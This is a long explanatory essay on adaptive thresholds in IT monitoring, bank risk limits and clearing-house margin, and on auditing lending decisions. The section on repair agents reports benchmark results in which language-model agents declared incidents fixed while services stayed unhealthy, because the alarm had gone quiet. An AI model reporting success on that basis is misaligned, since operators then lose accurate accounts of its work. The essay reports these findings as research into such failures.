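The providers' own documentation describes this weakness. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* explains that the thresholds come from the last ten days of data and that slow changes "probably won't trigger an alert". AWS presents adaptation to a "slow, long-term trend" as a benefit, because nobody has to adjust the alarm by hand. This adaptation is useful when the trend comes from more customers, but it can hide a memory leak, and the measurement may look the same in both cases. Security research has also shown that an attacker can shift a baseline by increasing harmful activity slowly enough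 for it to pass as normal.

### Google's advice against learned thresholds

In *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, Google's reliability engineers say they avoid "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds, and want everyone on the team to be able to understand the rules that page people. They make one exception for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in the number of user requests. The exception makes sense because when a network failure stops users from reaching a site, requests drop but the site records no failed ones.

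They argue more broadly that "unusual" and "bad" are different things. A processor running at 90% may be unusual but harmless, and doesn't justify waking anybody. In conference slides, Rabenstein (2016) described anomalies as neither symptoms nor causes, and accepted that complex detection could be useful, "but not for pages".

### Alerts derived from a service target

Google's alternative starts with a service level objective, a target for the quality of service users should get. Suppose the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, so a service with 10 million requests may fail 10,000 of them. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains how to turn this budget into alerts.

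Paging someone whenever the error rate over ten minutes reaches 0.1% would be a poor rule. It could fire 144 times a day on a service that still met its target. Google instead uses the burn rate, which is the current error rate divided by the rate the target allows. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days. The share used in a given period is

burn rate × hours / 720,

since 30 days contain 720 hours. An error rate of 1.44% is a burn rate of 14.4, which uses 14.4 / 720 = 2% of the budget in one hour. Google recommends these starting values for a 99.9% target.

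| Error rate | Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44% | 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% | Page |
| 0.6% | 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% | Page |
| 0.3% | 3 | 24 hours | 2 hours | 10% | Ticket |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% | Ticket |

The error rate must exceed the limit in both windows. The long window prevents a brief spike from paging anyone, and the short one makes the alert stop soon after the problem does. With steady traffic, a complete outage would trigger the first alert in about 52 seconds. The monitoring vendor Splunk has adopted the method with Google's numbers, according to its *Burn rate alerts*.

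The method also detects the slow failure, if the target covers delays. Suppose a request counts as failed when it takes more than 500 ms, a fixed limit that does not depend on the service's recent behavior. Normally, one request in 1,000 takes at least 400 ms, twice the typical time. If all delays grow by 1% a day, more than 0.1% of requests exceed 500 ms from about day 23, and an engineer receives a ticket a few days later.

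The burn-rate method also has gaps. A service with 10 requests an hour is allowed only seven failures in 30 days, so one random failure uses about 14% of the budget and pages someone. If the target is only 90%, a complete outage has a burn rate of 10, so the one-hour alert, which has a threshold of 14.4, can never fire. More fundamentally, these alerts respond to harm that users are already experiencing, so they give no warning that a disk will soon be full.

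### The case for learned baselines

People who offer learned baselines can reply that nobody could write a service target for each of 10,000 internal measurements. A missed target shows that customers are waiting too long, but the team still has to find out which measurements changed. In Conf42's *Smoke detectors in large scale production systems* (2022), an engineer from the monitoring company Last9 argued that static thresholds "no longer cut it" for large distributed systems, because traffic is seasonal and teams need to avoid alert fatigue.

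The evidence supports this for sudden changes. Siffer and colleagues tested SPOT on bursts of network scanning, and DSPOT flagged the fall in the share price of the French electricity company EDF after an explosion at one of its nuclear plants. Neither test covered gradual deterioration. Learned baselines can also miss regular cycles. Microsoft says its thresholds need three weeks of data to detect a weekly pattern and may miss one that repeats every two hours.

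The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google's engineers accept more complexity in capacity planning, where a mistake doesn't page anyone. A team could page people only when a service misses its targets, and use learned baselines to investigate. The two sides still disagree about companies that use a learned baseline as their only alarm.

### Agents that stop when the alarm goes quiet

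The choice of alarm matters more now that software also does the repairs. In 2025 AWS and Microsoft introduced agents based on language models that help operate cloud systems. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on *SREGym*, a test in which agents deal with one fault at a time, success rates reached 72.6% for diagnosis and 78.5% for repair. The paper's own test is closer to difficult working conditions, with about 60 overlapping faults in an hour and no notice of when each one begins. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A set of fixed rules without any language model came second. Tian and colleagues used two relatively cheap models, so their results may understate what the strongest ones can do.

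*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 20 repair tasks. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in about 64% of trials. The ten models failed 1,948 times in total, and in 756 of those failures the agent declared the job finished while the service was still outside its healthy limits. Often the agent had found the right repair but left behind damage such as a backlog of unprocessed work. More reasoning did not reliably help, because the agents "still declare once the alarm is quiet".

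Fu and colleagues could detect these mistakes because they had measured each application once while it was healthy and kept those limits fixed. A learned baseline would have been less reliable because it adapts to lasting faults. If each new day has a weight of 0.1 in the baseline, the alert for a lasting 50% rise in delay clears after a week, even though the delay remains. An agent that relied on the alert could then report a successful repair. *ITBench*, an earlier test of such agents, counts a fault as repaired when its alert clears.

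Agents can also learn from past repairs. *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026) describes AutoSRE, which searches a record of earlier incidents for actions that resolved similar problems. A slow failure that never raised an alert may be missing from that record.

### References outside the learning loop

A threshold derived only from recent behaviour can show that a service has changed quickly, but judging whether the service is bad requires a reference from outside that behaviour. The most important such reference is the service target. The people responsible for the product should set it, after asking what users need and what the operations team can deliver. Google notes that lowering a target involves "a product decision", which the team has to negotiate with everyone who depends on the service.

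Google's Bigtable database team once had so many alerts firing that its engineers often missed the problems that affected users. The team temporarily adopted an easier target and switched off email alerts, which gave the engineers time to fix the underlying faults. A learned baseline can relax an alarm just as much without anyone making a decision that others could question or planning to reverse it.

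Engineers should also set fixed limits where the equipment determines them, such as the size of a disk, and keep a dated copy of an approved baseline. The copy makes slow movement visible, as the frozen reference does for a retrained model. In the growing-delay example, an alert for a baseline more than 20% above the approved one would have fired on day 27. An engineer who knows why traffic has grown can then approve the new level. People can also control what the baseline learns from. InfoQ (2019) reported that AWS users can exclude chosen periods from training, which lets a team remove a known outage or an unusual sale.

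The operations team should not set the service target alone, since its members are paged when the service misses it and so have a reason to prefer an easier one. Managers also should not reset the target each quarter to whatever the service has just achieved. The target would then become another moving baseline, and a service that slows by 1% a day would pass every review even though its speed falls by more than half between reviews.

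## Risk limits and margin models that adjust to the market together

Banks and clearing houses set limits from recent market prices, and a bank that trades to stay within its limit moves those prices. Monitoring software, by contrast, does not change the server delays it measures. One bank's trades may be too small to matter, but if many banks apply similar rules to the same prices, they may all sell at once. A rule that is prudent for each bank can therefore endanger the whole market.

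### From a price move to a smaller position

Value-at-risk (VaR) estimates the loss that a portfolio will not exceed over a set period, with a stated probability. If a portfolio's one-day 99% VaR is £2.33 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. A VaR limit caps this figure. The limit may stay the same for years, but the position it allows depends on how volatile prices have been, which software re-estimates every day.

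A common method is an exponentially weighted average, the kind that monitoring systems use for baselines, applied here to squared returns:

new volatility² = 0.94 × old volatility² + 0.06 × (today's return)².

The weight of 0.94 comes from RiskMetrics, a method that J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s. If estimated daily volatility is 1% and the price then falls 5% in a day, the new estimate is √(0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 5²) = √2.44, or about 1.56%.

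If returns follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is 2.33 × volatility × position. A manager set the VaR limit at £2.33 million, which allowed a position of £100 million before the fall and allows £64 million after it. No one chose the new figure, which is 36% lower. The fall has already reduced the position to £95 million, so the trader has to sell £31 million. A 5% rise would reduce the allowed position just as much, because the volatility formula squares the return.

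### Fifty firms with the same rule

Suppose 50 firms each hold £100 million of the same asset under this rule, and every £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 4% the next day. Bad news causes the first fall, which is 5%, and the firms' own sales cause the later falls.

| Day | Price change | Volatility estimate | Largest position allowed | Sales by all 50 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.0% | 1.56% | £64 million | £1.55 billion |
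| 2 | −6.2% | 2.14% | £47 million | £0.67 billion |
| 3 | −2.7% | 2.18% | £46 million | None |

The price ends up 13.3% lower, although the news accounted for only 5%. If just one firm had used the rule, its sales would have moved the price by about 0.12%. The result also depends on how easily other investors absorb the sales. If £1 billion of sales lowered the price by 2% instead of 4%, the total fall would be 8.2%.

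Differences between the firms' models would also reduce sales. Firms with a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.94 would have to cut their positions by only about 10%. If half of the firms used 0.99, first-day sales would drop from £1.55 billion to £0.90 billion. A regulator who made every firm adopt the most accurate model could therefore make the market less stable.

In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside a system, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system itself generates and amplifies. They argue that endogenous risk does the greatest damage, and their evidence includes the 1987 stock market crash and the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund LTCM. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand likewise attribute much of the volatility in crises to feedback within the financial system.

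*Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders* simulates an economy in which many traders use risk systems that assume their trading does not affect market risk. Prices were lower and more volatile than without such systems, and slumps were deeper and lasted longer. The simulation does not show how strong the effect is in real markets.

The rule also encourages firms to take on more risk when markets are calm. Suppose a bank has £10 billion of capital and keeps its VaR equal to that amount. If VaR is 5% of assets, the bank can hold £200 billion of assets. If calm markets reduce VaR to 4%, it can borrow to hold £250 billion, and when VaR returns to 5%, it has to sell the extra £50 billion. The economists Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found this pattern in American investment banks, whose leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, rose as they grew and fell as they shrank.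 This tendency of a risk rule to loosen in calm markets and tighten in stressed ones, and so amplify market swings, is called procyclicality.

### How a clearing house calculates margin

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a derivative, so that neither loses money if the other defaults. It collects two kinds of payment. Variation margin covers losses that have already happened. If a trader's futures lose £1 million in a day, the trader pays that sum and the clearing house passes it to the traders who gained. Initial margin is collateral against the losses that could build up if a trader defaults and the clearing house needs several days to close the positions. The clearing house holds it for as long as the trader keeps the position.

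Software sets initial margin from recent volatility, much as it sets the largest position that a VaR limit allows. *Procyclicality in Central Counterparty Margin Models* (Odabasioglu, 2023) describes the model that Canada's derivatives clearing house uses for stock-index futures. The model updates its estimate of variance with a weight of 0.99 on the previous estimate, and sets margin to cover two days of price moves with 99.87% confidence, or three standard deviations. With daily volatility of 1%, margin is about 3 × 1% × √2 = 4.2% of the contract's value. A 5% price move would raise margin to 4.7%, or to 6.6% if the weight were 0.94. Even traders who gained from the move may have to post more collateral, because their positions have become riskier too.

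### March 2020

Markets fell sharply around the world when Covid-19 spread in early 2020. The Canadian margin rose from about 4% of the contract's value to around 12.5%, according to Odabasioglu's figures. Three international bodies of central banks and regulators, BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO, surveyed most of the world's clearing houses about the same weeks. Their *Review of margining practices* (2022) reports that total initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%. Exchange-traded derivatives such as stock-index futures accounted for roughly two-thirds of the increase, and their margin rose by 62%. Margin on ordinary share trades more than quadrupled from a low base, while margin on interest-rate swaps and currency derivatives rose by about 20%.

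To separate the models' effect from changes in trading, clearing houses recalculated margin as if every portfolio had stayed the same since the start of March. The recalculated margin rose about as much as actual margin, so most of the increase came from volatility and the models' response to it rather than from larger positions.

These increases added to a wider shortage of cash. Daily variation margin rose from about $25 billion in February to a peak of $140 billion on 9 March. Traders could post bonds as initial margin, but the share they posted in cash rose from 37% to 43%. More than half of the clients surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash, though some needed far more than they had expected.

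Few clients had to sell assets at distressed prices, partly because central banks stepped in to support funding markets. That makes it hard to tell how far the models would have driven prices down without that support. BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO say that margin calls were not the sole or main cause of that month's rush for cash. The evidence for a spiral like the one among the 50 firms is therefore weaker than the evidence for a joint tightening, which is strong.

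### Three European tools

European regulation requires clearing houses to use at least one of three tools against procyclicality. The first is a buffer that adds 25% to margin in calm markets, which the clearing house lets traders use up in stress. The second gives data from a past crisis a weight of at least 25% in the margin calculation. The third is a floor that keeps margin from dropping below the level implied by average volatility over ten years.

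Suppose a model's own margin rises from 4% of a contract's value to 12%, and the margin based on a past crisis is 16%.

| Tool | Margin in calm | Margin in stress | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| 25% buffer, fully released in stress | 5% | 12% | 7 points |
| 25% weight on crisis data | 7% | 13% | 6 points |
| Floor from ten calm years (4%) | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
| Floor from ten years with a crisis (6%) | 6% | 12% | 6 points |

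Every tool that reduces the increase does so by making traders post more margin in calm markets. Murphy, then at the Bank of England, and Vause measured this cost in *A CBA of APC* (2021) by testing the tools on dollar-yen futures with data going back to 1984. The buffer raised average margin by almost 25%, because the clearing house in the test released it only when the model's margin was in its highest 1%. The buffer did little to reduce the largest calls.

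For a portfolio of three currencies, the buffer made the largest margin calls bigger, probably because it magnifies any increase before its release. If the model's margin rises from 4% to 6%, for example, the trader's margin rises from 5% to 7.5%.

Murphy and Vause also tested raising the weight in the volatility formula from 0.98 to 0.995. On the dollar-yen futures, this change to the model itself cut the largest margin calls by more than adding any of the three tools as a safeguard did, and it raised average margin only slightly.

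Most derivatives clearing houses already had at least one of the tools in March 2020, but the tools helped little. Odabasioglu explains that the Canadian floor was too low because it was based on a ten-year period that began just after the 2008 crisis. The floor reduced the largest 30-day increase by about 10% and had no effect on the largest two-day increase.

With crisis data, the severity of the chosen crisis does not affect the size of the increase. If the crisis margin in the example were 20% instead of 16%, margin would go from 8% to 14%, which is still 6 points. Only the weight given to the crisis data affects the increase, and a weight of 25% cuts it by 25%. Many clearing houses chose this weight, the regulatory minimum. A weight of 50% would have halved the increase, but Odabasioglu considers the resulting margins impractically high in calm markets.

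*Mitigating margin procyclicality* analysed daily data on European portfolios and found that margin grew less during the Covid-19 stress under models with floors. This seems to conflict with the Canadian result, but the paper also found that the tools' effects depended heavily on calibration and on the portfolio. A floor based on data that include an earlier crisis may work where the Canadian one did not.

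### Models and buffers that overshoot

Many large clearing houses use filtered historical simulation, which adjusts past returns for changes in volatility. It divides each return by the volatility estimated at the time and multiplies the result by today's estimate. Suppose true volatility has just jumped from 1% to 3%, but the estimate is still 1%. A 6% loss is now two standard deviations, but the model records it as six. Once the estimate reaches 3%, the model rescales that loss to 6 × 3% = 18%, when a correct 99% margin would be about 7%. A few such days can keep margin too high until they drop out of the data, which may take a year.

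*The Impulsive Approach to Procyclicality* (Gurrola-Perez and Murphy, 2024) simulated this jump many times. A perfect model would have tripled margin. With a weight of 0.97, the filtered model's highest margin was on average about 5.5 times its lowest. For a simpler model that weighted the last 250 days equally, the ratio was only about 3.3. But the simpler model took an average of 198 days to reach 90% of the correct level, compared with 29 for the filtered one, and during that delay the clearing house would hold too little collateral. The study used simple versions of these models, and large clearing houses may calibrate theirs differently.

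It also tested the buffer under an all-knowing risk manager who released it the day after volatility rose. The model had not yet reacted, so the release lowered margin while risk was rising. The released money covered less than 10% of the margin that traders eventually had to post. A later release would have worked better. Anyone with authority to release a buffer therefore needs to know how quickly the model will respond, as well as whether a crisis has begun.

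### The objection that initial margin is the wrong target

Gurrola-Perez (2020), in *Procyclicality of CCP margin models*, argues that variation margin accounts for most of the money that clearing houses call for, so the focus on initial margin is misplaced. Tuning a model cannot remove variation margin payments, because they settle losses that have already happened. He adds that a margin model has to respond to risk, which limits how much it can safely be dampened. In his view, regulators should look at how all market participants interact instead of concentrating on clearing houses' models. Gurrola-Perez is head of research at the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association whose members include clearing houses.

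The figures for March 2020 partly support him. The highest daily call for initial margin was about half the highest for variation margin. But a clearing house passes variation margin on to other traders and keeps initial margin, so traders could not use the $300 billion for as long as they had to post it. ISDA's *COVID-19 and CCP Risk Management Frameworks* (2021) concluded that procyclical initial margin made the stress worse at certain points. ISDA represents derivatives dealers and their clients, who pay margin, so it has an interest in the opposite conclusion to his.

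Dampening a margin model's response to volatility can leave a gap in protection, as it did in March 2020 for trades that do not go through a clearing house. Most large banks calculate initial margin on these trades with a shared model called SIMM, which is designed to respond slowly to volatility. Its margins stayed roughly level that month. In a survey of banks and brokers, the share of cases in which a day's price move exceeded the margin rose from under 1% in February to over 5% in March, and the average shortfall rose from under $5 million to over $100 million. Some banks then had to consider asking each other for more collateral. The shortfalls they examined totalled just over $400 million, which was small compared with the model's total margin of more than $130 billion in June.

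### Energy, gilts and tariffs

Later episodes confirm that price losses can cause a cash crisis even when margin models contribute little. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, energy prices rose sharply. Power and gas producers had sold futures to protect against lower prices, so they had to pay variation margin immediately but would gain from the higher prices only when they sold their output. Their initial margin also rose. Gurrola-Perez and Murphy note that the British government set up a scheme that year to help energy firms that could not find enough cash for margin calls.

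That September, the prices of British government bonds, known as gilts, fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts. Many pension funds had borrowed against gilts or used derivatives tied to them, so they had to provide more collateral. They sold gilts to raise it, which lowered prices further and increased the next collateral calls. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of gilts to stop the spiral. The funds resembled the 50 firms in the example, although their need for cash came mainly from falling prices and borrowing rather than from a recalculated volatility estimate.

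In April 2025, new American tariffs made the S&P 500 share index fall 4.8% one day and 6.0% the next. Starting from a volatility of 1%, the formula with a weight of 0.94 would have given an estimate of about 2.1% after those two days, so a trader at a VaR limit would have had to halve the position. On 9 April the president suspended most of the new tariffs and the index rose 9.5%, which would have raised the estimate to about 3% and made the limit even tighter than after the falls.

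International standards now put more emphasis on making margin predictable. In 2022, BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO found that 46% of intermediaries could estimate a clearing house's margin call before it arrived, and that about a fifth of clearing houses let users simulate margin under different volatility conditions. IOSCO's *Global standard-setting bodies publish three Final Reports on margin* (2025) announced follow-up proposals for better simulation tools, common measures of how strongly margin responds to volatility, and rules for when staff may override a model.

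The EU's revised clearing law, in force since December 2024, requires firms that clear trades for clients to explain how margin might change when markets are under stress. European clearing houses must also use one of the three tools, while American regulators set a general principle and let each clearing house decide how to meet it. Better information helps traders set cash aside, but it doesn't stop their models from tightening together.

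### When people change the measure

A person may have good reason to override a risk model, for instance when a single freak price has inflated its estimate. JPMorgan's losses in 2012 show what can happen when the person benefits from a lower estimate. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office in London had built a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, and in January its VaR exceeded the limit. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 investigation, the bank temporarily raised the limit and then adopted a new VaR model, which cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This put the traders back within the limit without reducing their risk, and they kept buying. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion.

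The bank's own inquiry found that staff ran the new model by copying data between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved an estimate of volatility. The model had passed the bank's required review before it took effect. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model.

The automatic limit correctly signaled that the portfolio had become too risky. But forcing JPMorgan to sell could also have caused large losses, because the portfolio dominated its market and few other firms could buy it. The limit would have been more useful earlier, when the traders could still have reduced the portfolio cheaply.

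### Who should hold discretion

The JPMorgan case is a good argument against letting traders, or managers whose pay depends on profits, change the risk measure while they are over a limit. It applies less to clearing houses, whose staff have different incentives. A clearing house that competes for business may prefer a model that keeps margin low in calm markets, as Murphy and Vause point out, even if margin then has to rise faster in a crisis. A regulator can consider the whole market, but may act late or give way to firms that want lower margin.

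As with updates that people reject, a clearing house can compare the results of each override with what the model would have produced without it. If staff overrides usually reduced sudden margin calls without leaving more losses uncovered, staff would have a good claim to keep their discretion. If overrides mostly helped the clearing house win business or a large member avoid a call, someone independent should make them.

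Such comparisons would not show how one clearing house's decision affected prices elsewhere. To find that out, regulators could give many firms the same shock, collect the trades that each firm's rules would produce, and then give the firms the combined effect on prices for another round. The Bank of England ran an exercise like this with about 50 firms in 2023 and 2024. Regulators could repeat it with different volatility weights, floors and rules for releasing buffers, and compare the size of margin calls, the uncovered losses and the average cost of margin.

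If firms' separate choices produced small margin calls and few forced sales in these tests, regulators could let firms choose their own settings. If each firm's model passed its own tests but the combined sales still caused a spiral, only an authority that could see all the firms would have the information to decide when to loosen the rules. That authority would need much better data than regulators had in March 2020. BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO found that most of them could not or would not provide figures on the variation margin that funds and other non-bank clients paid outside clearing houses.

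## Reconstructing which threshold was in force

The regulators who reviewed March 2020 could not get all the figures they needed, and someone reviewing a single decision can have the same difficulty. Suppose a lender offers instant loans at an online checkout. A model gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, and the lender refuses anyone who scores at or above a threshold, which a tuner resets every hour. The tuner sets the threshold to 74 at 13:00 and to 70 at 14:00. At 14:03 a customer applies and scores 71, so the lender refuses her.

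Seven months later she asks why the lender refused her. By then the tuner has run more than 5,000 times. She may be asking any of three questions, and each needs different records to answer: which threshold the lender applied to her, why it was set at that value, or whether someone like her would have got the loan an hour earlier.

### What the lender must have kept

| Record | What it contains in this case | What happens without it |
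|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the lender saw them | Income of £2,100 a month, one missed payment | Nobody can recalculate her score |
| Scoring model and its training data | Version 312, trained on loans up to 1 March | Nobody can tell where the 71 came from |
| Threshold version | 70, in use on this server since 14:01 | Nobody can tell whether 71 was too high |
| Tuner's code and settings | The cost of each kind of mistake, a permitted range of 60 to 80 | Nobody can explain why the threshold fell |
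| Tuner's data | The past loans available for the 14:00 update | Nobody can repeat the update |
| Random seed | The number that determined which 20,000 loans the tuner sampled | A repeat may give a different threshold |
| Approval | The manager who approved the tuner and its range, with the date | Nobody can tell who accepted this way of setting thresholds |

The lender has to store the threshold version with each decision, because the time of the decision is not enough to identify the threshold. An update can take minutes to reach every server, so one server might start using a threshold of 70 at 14:01 and another at 14:05.

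An approval record also doesn't prove which version ran. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) reports that many American jurisdictions require certified voting software, but that updated, uncertified versions have often replaced it under pressure to add features or fix bugs.

### Keeping old records intact

Many programs overwrite a setting when it changes, so a threshold of 70 that is replaced at 15:00 is lost. An append-only event log adds an entry for each change and never alters the old ones. An investigator can find the threshold in force on a given server at 14:03 by reading the last entry for that server before that time.

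But Kroll and colleagues warn that staff or attackers can rewrite a log. One protection is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anything in the data changes. If somebody changes the 14:00 threshold from 70 to 72, that entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes, so the lender should regularly give a copy of the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor.

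Each fact about the customer needs two timestamps, one for when it was true and one for when the lender learned it. Suppose she had paid the overdue bill at 11:00, but her bank did not report this until 16:00. If the lender's database shows only that the bill was paid at 11:00, someone who recalculates her score later might get 63 and conclude that the lender broke its own rule. A bitemporal database stores both times, so it would show that the lender followed its rule but used outdated information.

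The tuner's data take up more space than the thresholds do. If each loan record takes 2 kilobytes, saving a full copy of the 20,000 sampled loans every hour would use about 350 gigabytes a year. Versioned storage needs much less because it saves each record once and keeps a list of the records each update used.

### Replaying the decision and the update

Deterministic replay means running the old code again with the recorded inputs, clock times and seed, then comparing the result with the original. Replaying the customer's application should give a score of 71 and a refusal, and replaying the 14:00 update should give a threshold of 70.

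Reproducing the threshold of 70 does not explain why it dropped. To find the cause, an engineer can rerun the tuner with one input changed at a time. For example, the lender may have learned of twelve new defaults at 13:40. If the tuner returns 74 without them, they caused the drop. This test can fail when either of two inputs was enough to cause the drop, because removing just one still leaves the threshold at 70.

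The lender can more easily work out whether someone else would have got the loan an hour earlier. A person with a score of 71 would have passed at 13:55, when the threshold was 74. If 900 people applied between 14:00 and 15:00 and 36 of them scored from 70 to 73, the change in threshold decided the outcome for those 36. If the scoring model also changed at 14:00, the lender must rescore all 900 with the old version. The answer may differ for the customer herself, because inputs such as the number of loans she had applied for that day could have been different at 13:03.

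Replay also requires control of randomness. Kroll and colleagues examined the lottery through which the US State Department awards some immigrant visas. The lottery software took random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. Recording a seed, from which the program derives all its random choices, makes the process repeatable. But a dishonest lender could try thousands of seeds and keep one that produced the threshold it wanted. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues suggest combining a random value from a trusted outsider with one that the organisation fixed in advance.

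### Where replay fails

Some of the data may be gone, because European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions such as legal claims. If the lender has erased 60 of the 20,000 loans, a replay on the other 19,940 might give a threshold of 71. The lender can reduce this problem by keeping the tuner's totals of how many defaults each possible threshold would have prevented and how many good customers it would have refused. A tuner that picks the cheapest threshold uses only these totals. A neural network's training data has no such short summary, so erasure can make the training impossible to repeat.

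Outside services create another gap. If the lender asked a credit agency about the customer at 14:03, the same request today may return a different answer. The lender can store the original answer and use it to replay its own decision, but only the agency can reconstruct how it reached that answer.

The same calculation can give different results on different machines, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. If a machine that keeps only three significant digits adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep many more digits, but graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts can depend on the chip. The differences rarely matter for one score, but they can build up over a long training run,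 and a retrained model might score somebody at 69.9 instead of 70.1. The lender should therefore keep the trained model itself rather than rely on retraining to reproduce it.

### Committing to a rule in advance

A customer may not trust records that the lender could have changed. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic commitments, which they compare to a sealed document held by a third party. The lender computes a short code from the threshold and a random key, then publishes the code. Outsiders cannot work out the threshold from it. If the code were computed from the threshold alone, an outsider could try every value from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. If a court later asks, the lender reveals the threshold and the key, and anyone can check that they produce the published code. It is practically impossible for the lender to find a different threshold and key that produce the same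 code.

Kroll and colleagues want organisations to publish commitments well before they make decisions, so that nobody can write a rule to fit a particular person. A tuner that runs every hour sets its thresholds too late for that. The lender could instead commit once to the tuner's code and settings, and then to each new threshold before using it. A single threshold updated hourly would require 8,760 commitments a year. The lender would have to number them and publish exactly one for each hour. Otherwise, it could commit to several thresholds for the same hour and later reveal whichever suited it.

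A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed decision, without revealing any of the three. The lender could prove that it had used the 14:00 threshold while keeping its model secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applied commitments and such proofs to secret surveillance orders and found that they ran efficiently. Proving that a tuner processed 20,000 loans correctly would take far more computation than proving that 71 meets a threshold of 70.

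A commitment also can't stop the lender from destroying the key. A court would then know that the lender had misbehaved, but not what the threshold had been. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an authority could assume the worst, as American courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. This would be unfair to a lender that erased data because the law required it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a record-keeping system that prevents back-dating but allows deletions that the record-keeper can account for.

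Proof that the lender followed its rule does not show that the rule was fair. *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017) replies to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from code.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

To find out whether the lender treats groups of customers differently, an auditor has to examine many decisions. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take several months. A system that adjusts its threshold every hour would set more than 2,000 thresholds in three months.

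One paper examines what an auditor can establish if the owner replaces the model during the audit. Its main measure is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the owner used before, but the owner must disclose the family of models that the new one will come from. The auditor uses a sample of the old model's decisions to look for models in this family that produce the same difference between groups.

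For a finite family, the number of cases required to find one such model is, up to a constant factor,

(18 / ε²) × ln(8 × number of models / δ),

where ε is the permitted error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. A tuner that can only choose among 100 thresholds for a fixed score corresponds to a family of 100 models. With an error of 5 percentage points and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 70,000 cases. For an error of 1 point, it gives about 1.7 million. The auditor could also try to find every threshold that keeps the difference between groups the same, though this may take more cases. The lender could then restrict the tuner to those thresholds, which would turn the audit's result into a constraint envelope.

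The guarantee does not cover updates outside the disclosed family. Ajarra and Basu also prove that some families are so flexible that no finite number of cases is enough. In their experiments with 1,000 cases, the estimated difference between groups was off by 2.3 percentage points on one dataset and 0.8 on the other, both above their stated tolerance of 0.5.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, study audits done after a series of updates. The audits compare each updated model with the original, frozen one on the same new cases, to see whether updating widened the gap between two groups' error rates. In one example, the frozen model has an error rate of 50% for both groups, while the updated model has 50% for one and 55% for the other, so the gap has widened by 5 points. With 2,000 cases from the first group and 500 from the second in each period, an audit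 would on average report an increase of only about 3 points.

This happens because the audit counts a chance difference in either direction as a gap, so the frozen model looks less equal than it is. Adding more periods of the same size makes the result more consistent but doesn't bring it closer to 5.

The way the auditor calculates uncertainty also affects the audit's conclusions. In 2,000 simulated audits, switching from one standard method to another raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that updating had narrowed the gap when it had not.

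These audits need the true outcome of each case, which a lender doesn't have for people it refused. They also depend on the version records described above. Ceross and Zhu point out that two models can agree on every case in a sample without being identical. For example, thresholds of 70 and 71 lead to different decisions only for people who score exactly 70. If one applicant in 1,000 scores 70, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including none.

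### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so it does not expressly require a lender to record each threshold or the tuner's data. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, says otherwise. Once these duties apply, a lender that keeps logs only for the minimum period could have none left when the customer asks in the seventh month.

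*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor supervision. For a tuner, this would mean recording both the manager's approval and what the manager knew when giving it.

European rules for algorithmic trading are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016 requires investment firms to record the date and nature of every material change to their trading software, and who made and approved it. Their surveillance systems must be able to replay order and transaction data. Firms must also check their trading logs against the records of exchanges, brokers and other partners, which gives investigators a second copy that the firm cannot rewrite. When a lender refuses someone,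 the only record outside the lender may be the message the customer received.

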